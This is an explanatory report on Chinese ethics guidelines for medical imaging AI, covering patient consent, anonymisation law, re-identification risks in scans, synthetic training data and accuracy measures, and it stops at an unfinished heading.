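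Imaging software can run automatically on every chest CT before a doctor opens the scan, so a poster in the waiting room would not be enough to let patients refuse. Staff would have to record a refusal before the scan and stop the software for that patient. In a hospital that uses software to put urgent cases first, a patient who opts out may wait longer, and the hospital should explain that too.

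Outside research, patients rely on general law. Under China's Civil Code, doctors must explain a patient's condition and treatment, and need explicit consent for surgery and for special examinations or treatments. Using software to read an ordinary CT probably doesn't make it a special examination. The Personal Information Protection Law lets people refuse important decisions made solely by automated means, but this rarely helps when a radiologist examines the scan and signs the report.

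Lin Yongtao (2025), in *医疗人工智能、医疗决策与医疗说明义务*, proposes a more detailed duty based on German law. How much a doctor has to explain would depend on the software's device class, with the highest-risk products treated like experimental therapies and the lowest-risk like standard ones. Under data law, a fully automated decision would require an account of its logic and consequences, and any other decision only basic information. A lung-nodule detector is usually in the highest class but leaves the decision to a doctor, so it would need a full explanation under the device-class rule and a short one under the data-law rule. The device class is a poor guide, because software that hospitals have used every day since 2018 is hardly experimental. Most patients would benefit more from a few plain sentences on what the software looks for, how often it is wrong and who makes the decision.

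## Can a medical scan be made anonymous?

A hospital can make a scan much harder to trace to a patient, but it probably can't make it fully anonymous while keeping it useful for research. Names and dates are easy to delete, but the shape of the brain or ribcage stays in the picture, and software can use it to match two scans of the same person.

The guidelines set a standard that most hospitals cannot meet. Under section 5.1, nobody should be able to identify a patient from shared scans, directly or indirectly, or reverse the processing that made the scans anonymous. The Subcommittee applies this standard to sharing for research and for public-interest work such as health statistics, and makes no exception for patients who have agreed to the sharing.

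### Masking or anonymisation?

The Subcommittee calls this processing "masking" (脱敏) and defines it loosely as a way of shielding sensitive data, so blacking out a name would qualify. But the two conditions in section 5.1 are those that Article 73 of the Personal Information Protection Law sets for anonymisation, which is a much higher standard.

The law also has a weaker category, de-identification, in which nobody can identify the person without additional information. A scan with a code number in place of the name is de-identified, because the hospital's list still connects the code to the patient. Under Article 4 of the law, anonymised information is no longer personal information, so a company can use it without consent and the patient has no further rights over it. A de-identified scan is still sensitive personal information. *Legal protection of personal health information in medical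 AI applications in China* (Tian and Ning, 2026) explains that anyone relying on consent to use such a scan needs separate consent for that use. A hospital that reads only the definition of masking could delete the names, send the scans to a developer and wrongly assume that the law no longer applies.

Chinese legal scholars doubt that anyone can meet Article 73 if it means zero risk. Xu Ke (2024), in *复活僵尸法条*, calls the anonymisation clause a "zombie" provision that nobody uses. *个人信息匿名化的理论基础与制度建构* (2024) proposes a more practical reading, in which data "cannot be restored" if restoring it would involve far more difficulty and time than an ordinary party would accept. The standards committee TC260 also accepted some risk in a draft guideline of September 2025, which calls for irreversibility and an "extremely low" risk of re-identification (Mok 2025, *Secretariat of the National Technical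 Committee 260 on Cybersecurity*).

The guidelines don't specify which reading applies, but only a risk-based one is workable. The hospital has to keep the original scan in the patient's medical record, and anyone with access to the archive could identify the patient by comparing the original with the shared copy. Preventing that would mean distorting the copy until it was useless. So "irreversible" can only sensibly mean irreversible for the people who receive the scan.

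### What hospitals remove, and what it costs

Most scans are stored in a format called DICOM, which combines the image with a header. The header holds the patient's name, ID number and birth date, along with the hospital, the time of the scan and the scanner's settings.

| Step | What it removes | What the research can lose |
|---|---|---|
| Clean the header | Name, patient number, birth date, hospital | Links to the patient's other records; scanner details if the hospital deletes everything |
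| Redact text in the image | Names and dates that the machine wrote into the picture, common in ultrasound | Small parts of the image, sometimes with measurements |
| Remove or replace the face | Features that face recognition can use | Tissue around the eyes, mouth and jaw |
| Coarsen dates and ages | Details that someone could match to a known hospital visit | Exact age, season, sometimes the time between scans |
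| Coarsen or drop rare diagnoses | Combinations that fit only one patient | The rare cases that are hardest to collect |

Deleting the whole header is safest for privacy, but developers can't run the tests across scanners without knowing which scanner produced each image. A hospital should keep the make and settings and delete the serial number.

Text in the image is easy to miss. In 2017, Google and the US National Institutes of Health cancelled the release of 100,000 chest X-rays two days before publication because the images still contained personal information (Packhäuser, Gündel and colleagues, 2022, *Deep learning-based patient re-identification is able to exploit the biometric nature*). Newer tools automate much of the work of removing such information. *Evaluating the impact of different deface algorithms on deep learning segmentation software* describes a commercial program that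 cleans the header, finds and redacts text in the image, and shifts dates at random while preserving the intervals between them.

Beijing's draft anonymisation standard, *数据匿名化处理技术要求* (2025), includes a worked example for dates and diagnoses, using records of more than 15,000 operations on the arteries of the neck. The hospital replaces a 65-year-old's age with the band 65–69, keeps only the city from the address, and records an operation on 18 March as "day 3 after admission". It also changes laboratory values at random by up to 5% and removes features found in fewer than one case in 1,000. That last step would seriously weaken a study of rare diseases, whose patients the Subcommittee wants researchers to pay special attention to.

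The draft measures the result with k-anonymity. K is the size of the smallest group of patients who share the same age band, sex, city and similar details. The hospital multiplies K by one factor for how widely it will share the data and another for how secure the setting is. The score should be at least 1. The sharing factor is 1/5 for one outside organisation and 1/20 for publication. In the example, K is 7. With average security (a factor of 1), the score is 1.4 for sharing with one company, which passes, and 0.35 for publication, which fails.

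This method works for tables, and the draft expressly excludes unstructured data such as images. No two patients have identical CT scans, so if an attacker can identify someone from the scan itself, K is 1 no matter how carefully the hospital has coarsened the ages and dates.

### Matching a head scan to a photograph

Head MRI and CT scans capture the skin as well as the brain, so a program can rebuild the patient's face from them. Schwarz, Prakaashana and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing de‐facing software MiDeFace and mri_reface according to privacy protection*, tested whether such faces could identify 207 volunteers at the Mayo Clinic in the United States. Microsoft's face recognition service matched the volunteers' photographs to the correct MRI in 203 cases, or 98%. After the researchers altered the faces in the scans, the rate fell to 8.2% with one program and 11.6% with another. Both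 rates were still above the 0.5% or so expected from guessing, so some risk remained.

Microsoft has since restricted access to its service, but free software also works fairly well. In *Measuring the Potential Risk of Re‐identification of Imaging Research Participants*, Prakaashana, Savvides and colleagues (2025) used it to match 58–59% of 182 people to their MRI scans. *Facial feature removal in magnetic resonance imaging scans* cites earlier match rates of 78–83% for CT and up to 42% for PET, a type of nuclear medicine scan.

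These experiments test a fairly easy attack, in which the attacker has a photograph of a known person and looks for that person in a small collection of scans. Speakers at a US National Cancer Institute workshop pointed out that it is much harder to start with an unknown scan and search the whole population (*Summary of the National Cancer Institute 2023 Virtual Workshop*). The easier attack is still realistic, because a colleague or relative may know that someone took part in a particular study and could use a holiday photograph to find that person's scan and the diagnosis attached to it.

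Removing the face from a scan is therefore worthwhile. *Toward AI-Ready Medical Imaging Data* (2025) reports that two large platforms for sharing brain scans, the Human Connectome Project and OpenNeuro, require it. The Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative, a long-running American study, tested four ways of removing the face on 183 scans and found only small effects on its brain measurements (*Implementation and Validation of Face De‐Identification (de‐facing) in ADNI‐4*).

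Removing or replacing the face in a scan does much more damage for cancers of the head and neck. Wang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of Defacing Techniques on Medical Images for Radiation Therapy*, compared four programs on scans from 185 cancer patients. They measured privacy by AUC, the probability that face recognition gives two images of the same person a higher score than images of two different people. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect matching. The most protective program, which slices off the face along a plane, lowered the AUC to 0.61–0.74, but in the brain patients' scans it changed the volume of the mouth cavity by 87% on average. A program that substitutes an average face did far less damage, with a 5% change in the volume of the eyes, but left an AUC of 0.70–0.91. Wang and colleagues had no photographs and used the original scans for matching,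 so their figures can't be compared with the Mayo Clinic's.

### Matching one scan to another

Removing the face from a scan leaves other parts of the body that can identify the patient. In 2022, Packhäuser and colleagues trained a neural network on pairs of chest X-rays, half of which came from the same patient. The images came from a public collection of 112,120 X-rays of 30,805 people. The network correctly classified 95.6% of 100,000 new pairs as showing the same person or different people. One version identified 86% of matching pairs taken twelve years apart. The network relied mainly on the shape of the lungs and ribs, which a hospital can't remove from a chest X-ray.

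The 95.6% figure overstates how easily the network could pick one person out of a large archive. The network wrongly matched 1.8% of the pairs from different people, so comparing one X-ray with those of 100,000 strangers would produce about 1,800 false matches. But an attacker can instead rank the images by similarity and take the closest. When Packhäuser and colleagues did that, the top result came from the right patient 99.6% of the time.

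Later research showed that the brain itself can also identify a person. In work from early 2026, Bajar and colleagues applied four face-removal methods to brain scans and could still match 66–73% of people by features of the brain. *Quantifying privacy risks in foundation model representations of brain MRI* (2026), a newer study by Bajar, Arcolezi and colleagues, reports this result and tests a possible defence, in which a hospital shares an embedding instead of the scan. An embedding is a list of a few hundred or thousand numbers that a ready-made neural network computes as a summary of the image.

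Bajar and colleagues compared the embedding of each scan in two collections, of 150 and 69 people, with those of all the other scans to find the closest match. With the riskiest of five networks, the closest match belonged to the same person 92% of the time in the larger collection and 99% in the smaller. With the safest network, the figures were 14% and 78%. Guessing would be right about 1% of the time. None of the networks had been built to recognise people, so a hospital can't assume that an embedding is anonymous just because the network was built for another purpose.

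Researchers disagree about how far this applies to other kinds of scan. Nebbia and colleagues reported similar matching for retinal images and chest X-rays in 2025, and Engelmann and colleagues replied in 2026 that near-identical images explained the result. Bajar and colleagues reduced that problem by leaving out repeat scans from the same session. But their collections are small, and matching gets harder as the number of people grows.

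Defences against this kind of matching are at an early stage. *Optic Disc Fundus Images Retain Biometric Identity Signals Under Deep Learning* reports that researchers have weakened the identifying features in retinal images while keeping the signs of disease. In March 2026, a group led by Rui Santos expressed "cautious optimism" that better model design and rules on use can contain the risk, according to AuntMinnie's *Researchers optimistic on healthcare AI privacy risk fixes*. Hospitals do not yet have a routine tool that hides the patient's identity in a chest or brain scan while keeping everything a researcher might need.

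An attacker needs a second scan with the patient's name on it, which limits the danger from strangers more than from people inside the health system. China's regional image clouds hold named scans from many hospitals, and someone with access to one could look for matches in a supposedly anonymous research collection. Matching software also has legitimate uses. Ueda and Morishita (2023), in *Patient Identification Based on Deep Metric Learning for Preventing Human Errors*, proposed it for catching X-rays filed under the wrong patient, and Heinrich, Hubig and colleagues (2025), in *Computer vision-based personal identification using 2D maximum intensity projection CT images*, studied chest CT as a way to identify unknown people in emergencies.

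### Irreversible and traceable at once

The Subcommittee also wants researchers to be able to trace how they used the data, and others to be able to trace and audit the results. Much of this is possible with anonymous scans. A log can show that an engineer opened file 4,107 on a certain day and that the file was used to train version 3 of a model, without showing whose scan it is.

Anonymity becomes a problem when someone needs to trace a scan back to the patient. Suppose a developer's radiologist notices a tumour that the hospital missed. If the scan is truly anonymous, nobody can warn the patient. The hospital also can't check a doubtful label against the original report.

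Research on outcomes has the same difficulty. A model that predicts which lung nodules will become cancer has to learn from what happened to patients years after the scan. For old scans, the hospital can attach the later diagnosis before anonymising the record. That doesn't work for patients still under observation, because each new result has to be matched to the right patient's record.

Coded scans would solve this, but a strict reading of section 5.1 rules them out because the hospital can use its list to reverse the process. Beijing's draft is more lenient. In its example about blood pressure drugs, software uses a secret key to turn each patient's insurance number into a pseudonym, and a separate trusted body holds the key. The draft treats the data as anonymised because the analysts work in a closed environment and can't obtain the key. This is a reasonable compromise, but it comes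 from a local draft, so a hospital that uses it can't be sure a regulator would agree.

### Sharing without giving the scans away

The safer course is to treat shared scans as personal data, get consent, and limit what the recipient can do with them. The simplest way to limit use is to send coded scans to named researchers under a contract that forbids them to identify anyone or pass the data on. This costs little and still allows follow-up, but once the files are on the recipient's computers, the hospital has to trust the recipient to keep to the contract.

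A secure computing room gives the hospital more control because the scans stay on a system that the hospital or a trusted operator runs, and researchers log in to work on them. Under the Beijing draft, the system should record every action and block bulk downloads, and in the hospital example a person checks all results before they leave. That check works for a table of averages but works badly for a trained model, because no reviewer can read through millions of numbers to see whether they contain traces of a patient. The room also needs enough computing power for developers to train a model.

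In federated learning, each hospital receives the same starting model, trains it on its own scans and returns only the changes to the model's numbers. A central server averages the changes and sends out the improved model for another round. Because no scans leave the hospital, the masking rule would not normally apply. The Subcommittee encourages this method in a list of promising technical directions in section 5.2, but doesn't mention its risks.

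Patient information can still leak in two ways. Someone who sees a hospital's changes to the model may be able to work out features of the scans used to make them, and may even reconstruct an image if the training round used few scans. Encryption that shows the server only the combined total makes this harder. The finished model can also reveal who was in the training data, and encryption during training does not help prevent that.

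Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, measured this second risk. Models tend to be slightly more confident about records they trained on. An attacker who already has a patient's scan can submit it to a model and compare the model's confidence with that of a similar model. Higher confidence suggests that the scan was in the training data and, if the model was trained only on cancer patients, that this person had cancer. Knolle and colleagues trained 200 models on each of seven medical datasets, leaving out different patients each time. On average the attack did little better than guessing, but for a few patients it was almost always right.

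Larger models were more vulnerable. On a collection of skin images, the smallest model exposed nobody to near-certain detection, while one of the larger ones exposed about one patient in ten. Knolle and colleagues point out that federated learning gives no protection against this attack, because the attacker needs only the finished model. *Memorisation bias in medical AI* (2026) reports a related problem that requires no attacker. Training on a patient's old records shifted the model's predictions for that patient's later records, even when the patient's health had changed, which could lead to a wrong diagnosis. Some image-generating models can also reproduce scans from their training data.

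The best-tested defence is differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can influence the model and adds random noise during training. The attack became less successful as Knolle and colleagues strengthened this protection. More noise usually makes the model less accurate, so developers have to choose how much accuracy to give up. Hellmich (2026), in a press release from the Technical University of Munich, reports that the researchers also want developers to assess the risk to individual patients before releasing a model and to strictly control access to it. A hospital that joins a federated project should ask for both, since an average risk score would have hidden the patients in most danger.

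### Other data security duties

Besides masking, the Subcommittee asks in section 5.1 for a security system that protects data from collection to destruction in basic experiments, clinical trials and translation. It should prevent leaks, damage, tampering and loss. Large collections need a high level of protection against outside attacks and unauthorised use.

Researchers also need a detailed data use agreement, backed by monitoring and audit. The Subcommittee lists what the agreement should cover but gives few details, so the Beijing draft is useful here too, even though its authors wrote it for tables:

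- **Purpose:** name the project, ban other uses and transfers, and set a date for deletion.
- **Permissions and access control:** give each person only the access the work requires, and regularly close accounts that are no longer needed.
- **Encryption:** protect scans in storage and in transit, and keep the keys safe. Where scans carry codes, the list of patients' names should also be on a separate system.
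- **Monitoring and audit:** record who did what and when, in logs that users can't alter, and raise an alarm at unusual activity such as a bulk export.

The draft also recommends a catalogue of everything the hospital has already shared. Someone can identify a patient by combining two collections that each look harmless, for example if one gives the patient's exact age and the other gives the exact date of the scan.

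The Subcommittee also wants the agreement to cover backup and recovery, which protect the research if a disk fails or an attacker locks the files. But every backup is another copy of the patients' scans. The agreement should therefore state how long backups are kept and who deletes them. Otherwise, a company could erase its working files at the end of a project and still have all the scans.

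## What data may a model learn from?

Under the guidelines, a model may learn from patients' scans, everyday photographs and artificial scans made by an algorithm. The Subcommittee excludes no kind of data. It asks researchers to use sources they can trace, label scans to one standard and say which images are artificial. These are sensible demands, but the Subcommittee doesn't mention that an artificial scan can be a near-copy of a real patient's, as has often happened in experiments.

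### The kinds of data

Section 2.2 of the guidelines sorts data by source and use, so the same CT scan can be training data for one team and test data for another.

| Kind | Meaning in the guidelines | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Raw data | Basic image data that a scanner produces from its detectors' signals | A chest CT that nobody has labelled |
| Pre-training data | Data for a first round of training, in which the model learns general features | Photographs of animals and cars |
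| Training data | Data from which the model learns its task | Chest CTs with outlined nodules |
| Synthetic data | Images from a mathematical model, an algorithm or generative AI, used to add to the training data | An artificial X-ray of a rare tumour |
| Validation data | Data for choosing the model's settings | Labelled CTs kept out of training |
| Test data | Data for a blind test of performance | Labelled CTs that the team keeps back until the end |

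Pre-training helps most when a team has few labelled scans. The Subcommittee calls pre-training data "in-domain" if they come from medical imaging but have labels for a different task, and "out-of-domain" if they come from elsewhere. It uses natural images, meaning everyday photographs, as an example of both kinds. They fit only the out-of-domain definition, so the in-domain example looks like a drafting slip. A better in-domain example would be a model that learns from X-rays labelled for pneumonia before a team trains it to find rib fractures. The slip does little harm because no rule in the guidelines depends on the distinction.

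Test data must stay unseen because a model can memorise the right answers for scans it has trained on. A high score on those scans is little evidence that it will read a new patient's scan correctly. A similar problem arises when different X-rays of one patient are in both the training and the test data, because the model may recognise the patient's ribs instead of the disease. And if a team tries twenty versions on the test data and publishes the best score, part of that score is due to luck.

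The Subcommittee calls for a "blind test" in its definition but sets no rule for keeping the test data separate. Beijing's 2023 draft inspection guide requires companies to keep the training, validation and test data free of any overlap, to prove this by searching for duplicates, and to store the test data in a closed system.

### Who labels the scans, and how often do they disagree?

The Subcommittee wants labels to be professional and accurate. A team needs one standard for who may label, which signs to look for, and how to mark, outline and measure them. Without it, one doctor might include the hazy rim of a nodule in the outline and another might leave it out.

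The guidelines don't specify how many people should label each scan. Commonly, two or more radiologists label it separately and a senior colleague settles disagreements. Under the Beijing draft, the company must decide in advance how many rounds of labelling to do, who arbitrates, and whether the labelling rules come from clinical guidelines or expert consensus. It must also be able to trace every case to the people who labelled, reviewed and arbitrated it. Software may suggest labels, but a person has to check them before use.

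Arbitration matters because radiologists disagree a lot. For the LIDC-IDRI, a public American collection of 1,018 chest CTs, four radiologists read each scan alone, then saw the others' marks and could change their own. At least one radiologist marked 2,669 spots as nodules of 3 mm or more, but all four agreed on only 928 of these (35%). Accepting any one reader's mark would therefore give a team almost three times as many nodules as requiring all four. The Subcommittee doesn't ask researchers to publish how often their readers disagreed, though this would help others judge the labels.

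A senior reader who settles a disagreement can still be wrong. For cancer, a biopsy, in which a pathologist examines tissue from the suspicious spot, is a better reference. The organisers of the Guangxi competition checked their labels against pathology results for this reason. If there was no biopsy, later scans can help, because a solid nodule that hasn't grown for two years is probably harmless.

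Doctors mainly biopsy patients whose scans already look worrying, so a dataset of only biopsy-proven cases will lack the many harmless spots that appear in ordinary use. This is selection bias, which the Subcommittee asks researchers to consider. They should use data with a clear origin and demonstrable scientific quality, and consider how the data are spread across sources and whether they are retrospective (already in an archive) or prospective (collected for the study). For instance, a team with scans from one cancer hospital should state that its patients were sicker than average.

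Under the Beijing draft, training data should be balanced, so a team may include extra cases of an uncommon disease, but test data should match the mix of cases that doctors see in practice.

### How and why teams make synthetic scans

One of the two main ways to generate a scan is a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one neural network produces images and a second classifies images as real or generated. Training adjusts both until the second network can hardly distinguish generated images from real scans. Zhu, Teng and colleagues (2025), in *人工智能在放射影像中的应用*, describe GANs as a way to make up for small collections, but warn that training can be unstable and that the images may not be realistic.

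Diffusion models have since become the mainstream method, according to *AI-driven quality enhancement of medical datasets*. The training program adds noise to real scans in steps until only static is left, and the network learns to reverse the process. To make a new scan, the network starts from random static and removes noise step by step. A text prompt, such as "small nodule in the right upper lung", can steer the result.

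The main attraction of synthetic scans is that they provide more examples of diseases that a hospital rarely sees. They also cost less to label, because the prompt already names the disease. A hospital may also hope to share them instead of its patients' scans, which would avoid many of the problems of anonymising real ones.

### Do synthetic scans make a model better?

Adding synthetic images to the training data usually helps, but the gains tend to be modest when a team already has plenty of real scans. *A Generative Foundation Model for Chest Radiography* (2025) added X-rays from a generator called ChexGen to the training data of a disease classifier. It measured AUC, the chance that the classifier ranks a random patient with a disease above a random patient without it. The average AUC across 14 findings rose from 78.0% to 79.7% with one synthetic image for every real one, and to 80.1%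 with two. Images from an older generator, RoentGen, raised it only to 78.5%, an increase that could be due to chance.

In *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* (2025), researchers added up to 565,000 synthetic X-rays to 66,000 real ones, and the classifier improved on most collections from outside the training data. On three of these collections, a classifier trained only on synthetic images did about as well as one trained on both kinds. Real scans are still necessary, because the image generator learns from them.

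The benefit of synthetic images is clearest where real data are scarce. *Pixel Perfect MegaMed* (2025) trained a classifier on a deliberately small set of real X-rays. The classifier almost completely failed to detect several conditions, including collapsed lungs, until the training set also included 2,000 synthetic images of each. But in *A Diffusion-Driven Fine-Grained Nodule Synthesis Framework for Enhanced Lung Nodule Detection* (2026), adding synthetic nodules improved detection only up to a point, after which the gains levelled off or shrank slightly.

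*CheXGenBench* (Dutt, Sanchez and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison, covering 11 generators trained on the same 237,388 chest X-rays. Their synthetic images helped with classifying disease but were of limited use for tasks that combine images and text, such as writing reports. Even the best generators struggled with rare conditions.

### Bias and missing anatomy

The weakness on rare conditions is serious because rare diseases are a main reason for using synthetic scans. *A Data-Interventional Framework for Auditing Privacy and Fairness in Generative Medical Imaging* (Dombrowski and Kainz, 2026) studied it by inserting an artificial mark into a few training images. The generators either left the mark out or reproduced the whole training image that contained it, whereas a good generator would draw the mark on new, invented patients.

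If rare diseases behave like the mark, a hospital with five cases would get either no new examples or copies of its five patients. An inserted mark is only a stand-in for a disease, but the encouraging *MegaMed* result doesn't contradict this finding, because that experiment used common conditions that the researchers had made scarce. The same problem can affect groups of patients. Dombrowski and Kainz warn in *Can Diffusion Models Generalize?* (2026) that generators often fail to learn the features of ethnic groups with few patients in the data, which biases any model trained on the output.

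The Subcommittee warns of bias amplification and "spurious correlations", meaning false clues. If most X-rays of collapsed lungs in an archive also show the tube that doctors insert to treat them, a generator could learn to draw the two together. Thousands of synthetic X-rays would then teach the next model to look for the tube. Realistic images don't prevent this. *Clinically Aware Synthetic Image Generation for Concept Coverage in Chest X-ray Models* (2026) points out that they can add visual variety without covering more of the combinations of findings that matter to doctors.

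In section 5.2, the Subcommittee also warns of hallucinations and distorted content in synthetic images. The evidence is stronger for missing anatomy than for invented disease. Radiologists who examined generated brain scans for *Unconditional latent diffusion models memorize patient imaging data* found that some lacked blood vessels or even the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain. A model trained on such scans could learn normal anatomy incorrectly.

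### How often do generators copy real patients?

The same study, by Dar and colleagues, is the most thorough test of copying in medical scans. They trained diffusion models on four collections: 242 heart CTs, 904 knee MRIs, 1,000 brain MRIs and 10,000 X-rays. Each model then produced as many scans as it had trained on. A separate network compared these with the training scans and counted a scan as a copy if it was unusually similar to one of them, even if flipped or slightly rotated.

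On average, 69% of the synthetic scans were copies, and 37% of the real scans had been copied. Copying was worst for the heart CTs, where copies made up 92% of one model's output. These figures include a few false alarms. When Dar and colleagues ran the same check on X-rays, it flagged 33% of those used to train the generator and wrongly flagged 6% of those that weren't.

It is less certain how exact the copies were. Two experts looked at 25 of the brain copies. One found no exact copies and the other found 12, though both accepted most of the rest as copies with small differences.

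Developers can reduce copying by flipping and slightly rotating the X-rays during training. When Dar and colleagues did this, the share of patients' images that the model reproduced fell from 33% to 6%, about the false-alarm rate, but some image quality was lost. A larger collection also lowered the share, from about 54% of 5,000 X-rays to 18% of 20,000. But the number of copied X-rays rose from about 2,700 to 3,500, so a lower percentage does not always mean that fewer patients are exposed. *Auditing Patient Privacy in Medical Generative Models* (Scardace, Guarnera and colleagues, 2026) reports that duplicate scans in the training data and overly long training also encourage copying.

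Some generators copy less. *CRAFT* (2026) tested a newer method and found no generated image with a similarity above 0.95 to a training image, on a scale where 1 means identical. A second check found two near-duplicates among 200 chest X-rays. These results are encouraging but weak evidence, because 200 images is a small sample and the similarity scale works badly when a copy is slightly shifted or rotated. Dutt and colleagues found high privacy risks in the generators they compared, whether the images were good or poor.

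It is also unclear which patients are most at risk. Scardace and colleagues cite research in which generators were more likely to memorise images from small groups. But *Rare, Distinctive, Memorized*, an audit of medical models adjusted using patient data, found that the rarest class was not the most memorised. Unusual-looking images were at extra risk, however common the diagnosis. A hospital therefore can't protect its patients just by removing rare diseases from the training data.

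### The rules for synthetic scans

The Subcommittee first requires researchers to clearly label synthetic data as synthetic. It doesn't specify where the label should go. The file's header and the collection's index are good places, because the model could learn a false association from a visible stamp on the image. The label should also stay with the file when someone copies it into another collection.

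Researchers must also disclose how they made the synthetic data, what the data are suitable for and what the risks are. A useful disclosure would name the generator, describe the real scans used to build it and list the conditions it reproduces poorly. It should also include a search for synthetic images that copy real scans, although the Subcommittee doesn't name copying as a risk. *Diagnostically Meaningful, Privacy-aware Synthetic Chest CT via Class-Conditional Latent Sampling* (2026) describes a suitable check, comparing each of 38,000 synthetic CT slices with two sets of 200,000 real ones used to build the generator. A copy that can be traced to a patient is in substance that patient's scan, so a hospital should treat it as personal data even if it is labelled synthetic.

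The ban on passing off synthetic data as real applies only when researchers mix the two "without explanation". A team may train on 66,000 real and 565,000 synthetic X-rays, for example, as long as it discloses the mix and doesn't present all 631,000 as coming from real patients.

Researchers also must not use synthetic data to deliberately exaggerate a model's performance. The easiest way to exaggerate it is to test the model on synthetic scans, particularly ones from the generator that supplied its training data, since they may repeat that data's simplified anatomy and false clues. The word "deliberately" (刻意) weakens the ban, because a careless team can produce the same inflated score and intent is hard to prove. The Beijing draft avoids the question of intent by ruling out, in principle, any artificial expansion of the test data.

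Researchers must not use synthetic data to avoid ethics review. Suppose a hospital trains a generator on its archive and gives the output to a company, which tells its ethics committee that the project involves no patients. The hospital's work clearly uses patients' scans, so the usual rules on review and consent apply to it. The company's position is less clear, because the Subcommittee doesn't explain what counts as avoidance. The company's committee should at least ask whose scans the generator learned from and whether anyone has checked the output for copies of them.

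### What came from Singapore

The last of the guidelines' 18 references is the *Proposed Guide on Synthetic Data Generation* (2024), from Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission. The Subcommittee doesn't say what it took from the guide, but the two definitions of synthetic data are very close. Both describe it as the product of a mathematical model, an algorithm or AI. The guidelines' labelling rule also resembles the advice in Singapore's guide to label synthetic data so that staff don't confuse it with the source data. The guide's list of good practices contains nothing like the guidelines' bans on inflating results and avoiding ethics review, so those probably come from elsewhere.

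The guide doesn't fully suit scans, because PDPC wrote it for structured data such as tables. It advises organisations to consider hiring experts for more complex data. It also recommends removing unusual records if the user doesn't need them, but in medical imaging these are often the rare cases.

The Subcommittee left out the guide's main subject, the risk that someone could identify a person from synthetic data. PDPC recommends simulating attacks on the data before release and controlling access to the generator as well as its output. On 20 July 2026, five weeks before the Chinese guidelines appeared, PDPC issued a revised version, the *Guide on Synthetic Data Generation*, which adds a simpler check. Organisations can measure the distance between synthetic and original records to make sure the generator hasn't memorised any of the originals. The Subcommittee cites the 2024 version, and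 the next revision of its guidelines would be a good time to add a similar check for scans.

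## How accurate must the software be, and how is that shown?

The guidelines set no minimum accuracy, only an undefined "appropriate standard" (适宜标准) for sensitivity, specificity and precision. The Subcommittee is clearer about evidence, asking researchers to test a model on different machines, in different hospitals and on different populations, then run clinical trials and real-world studies that show a measurable benefit to patients. Few products have got that far. Alibaba's software for finding pancreatic cancer is one of the most thoroughly tested Chinese systems and is very accurate, but nobody has yet shown that it helps patients live longer.

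### The three measures

The Subcommittee defines the measures in the standard way:

- Sensitivity = flagged patients who have the disease ÷ all patients who have the disease
- Specificity = cleared patients who don't have the disease ÷ all patients who don't have the disease
- Precision = flagged patients who have the disease ÷ all flagged patients

If a hospital screens 10,000 people by CT using software with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 90%, the results depend heavily on how common the disease is.

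| | 1% have the disease | 20% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 100 | 2,000 |
| Found by the software | 95 | 1,900 |
| Missed | 5 | 100 |
| People without the disease | 9,900 | 8,000 |
| False alarms | 990 | 800 |
| Precision | 95 ÷ 1,085 = 9% | 1,900 ÷ 2,700 = 70% |

The software is equally good in both columns. At 1%, healthy people outnumber patients by 99 to 1, so even a small error rate among the healthy produces far more false alarms than there are cancers. If p is the share of people who have the disease, the general formula is:

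precision = (sensitivity × p) ÷ [sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)]

A company that tests its product at a cancer hospital can truthfully report a precision of 70%, while a health-check centre that buys the product could see ten false alarms for every cancer. Precision means little unless the company also reports how many of the tested patients had cancer.

The Subcommittee's definitions also leave open what to count. They refer to "samples" (样本), which could be patients, scans or single spots on a scan. If a patient has six lung nodules and the software marks five, its sensitivity is 83% counted by nodule and 100% counted by patient. A team should state which unit it used.

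Sensitivity and specificity also depend on the threshold the developer chooses, which is the probability above which the software raises an alarm. Lowering it catches more disease but causes more false alarms. Researchers often report AUC because it doesn't depend on the threshold. AUC is useful for comparing models, but a hospital can't use it to estimate how many alarms to expect.

### Why one number would not fit

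Sensitivity matters most for a tool that detects bleeding in the brain, because a missed bleed can kill within hours, while a false alarm takes a doctor a few minutes to check. False alarms matter more when healthy people are scanned, because they can lead to more scans, a biopsy and weeks of worry.

Screening for pancreatic cancer requires unusually high specificity because the disease is so rare. LatePost's *阿里达摩院医疗 AI，十年拼出一张图* (2026) uses a rate of about one case in 10,000 people. At 99% specificity, screening 10,000 people would produce about 100 false alarms for one cancer. Alibaba's team therefore aimed for 99.9%, which would still produce about ten false alarms.

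Missing half of all cases would be dangerous in a tool for brain bleeds, but it can sometimes be acceptable in other tools. Hangzhou Net's *AI医生的“全科时代”来了* (2026) reports that another Alibaba model finds only half of the advanced precancerous changes in the gullet. Doctors normally need an endoscope to see these changes, so finding half of them on a CT that the patient was having anyway could be worthwhile, as long as nobody treats a clear result as proof of health.

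A single number makes even less sense for software that looks for many diseases at once. In September 2026, Alibaba's researchers and their hospital partners published DAMO RADAR, a model that looks for 146 conditions in 18 abdominal organs on CT scans taken with a contrast dye. Hangzhou Net gives its average AUC as 0.91, since raised to 0.95. The model could detect several conditions badly and still have a high average, so a committee would need the figures for each condition that doctors plan to use it for.

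One better approach is to decide how many false alarms are tolerable, then design the test to stay within that limit. *Developing Performance-Guaranteed Biomarker Combination Rules with Integrated External Information under Practical Constraint* (2026) does this for a test that would select people for pancreatic cancer screening. The test is for people with newly raised blood sugar, 0.44% of whom have the cancer. The researchers set the minimum precision at 1%, 1.5% or 2%. A precision of 2% means sending 50 people for further tests to find one cancer.

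By the formula above, a test that finds 90% of cancers needs a specificity of only about 80% to reach 2% precision in that group. Among adults in general, with 13 cases per 100,000, it would need 99.4%. A fixed national minimum specificity would therefore be far too strict for that group or far too lax for adults in general.

An ethics committee can get most of what it needs by asking the research team five questions:

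- Where will doctors use the software, and how many of the patients there are likely to have the disease?
- What threshold did the team choose, and did it choose it before looking at the test data?
- How many cases did the software find, miss and wrongly flag?
- How many false alarms should doctors expect for each true case, and what further tests would those patients have?
- How well do doctors do on the same scans without the software?

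The last question often matters most. Software with a sensitivity of 85% is a big improvement if doctors now find half the cases, but worse than current practice if they find 95%.

### How many patients does a test need?

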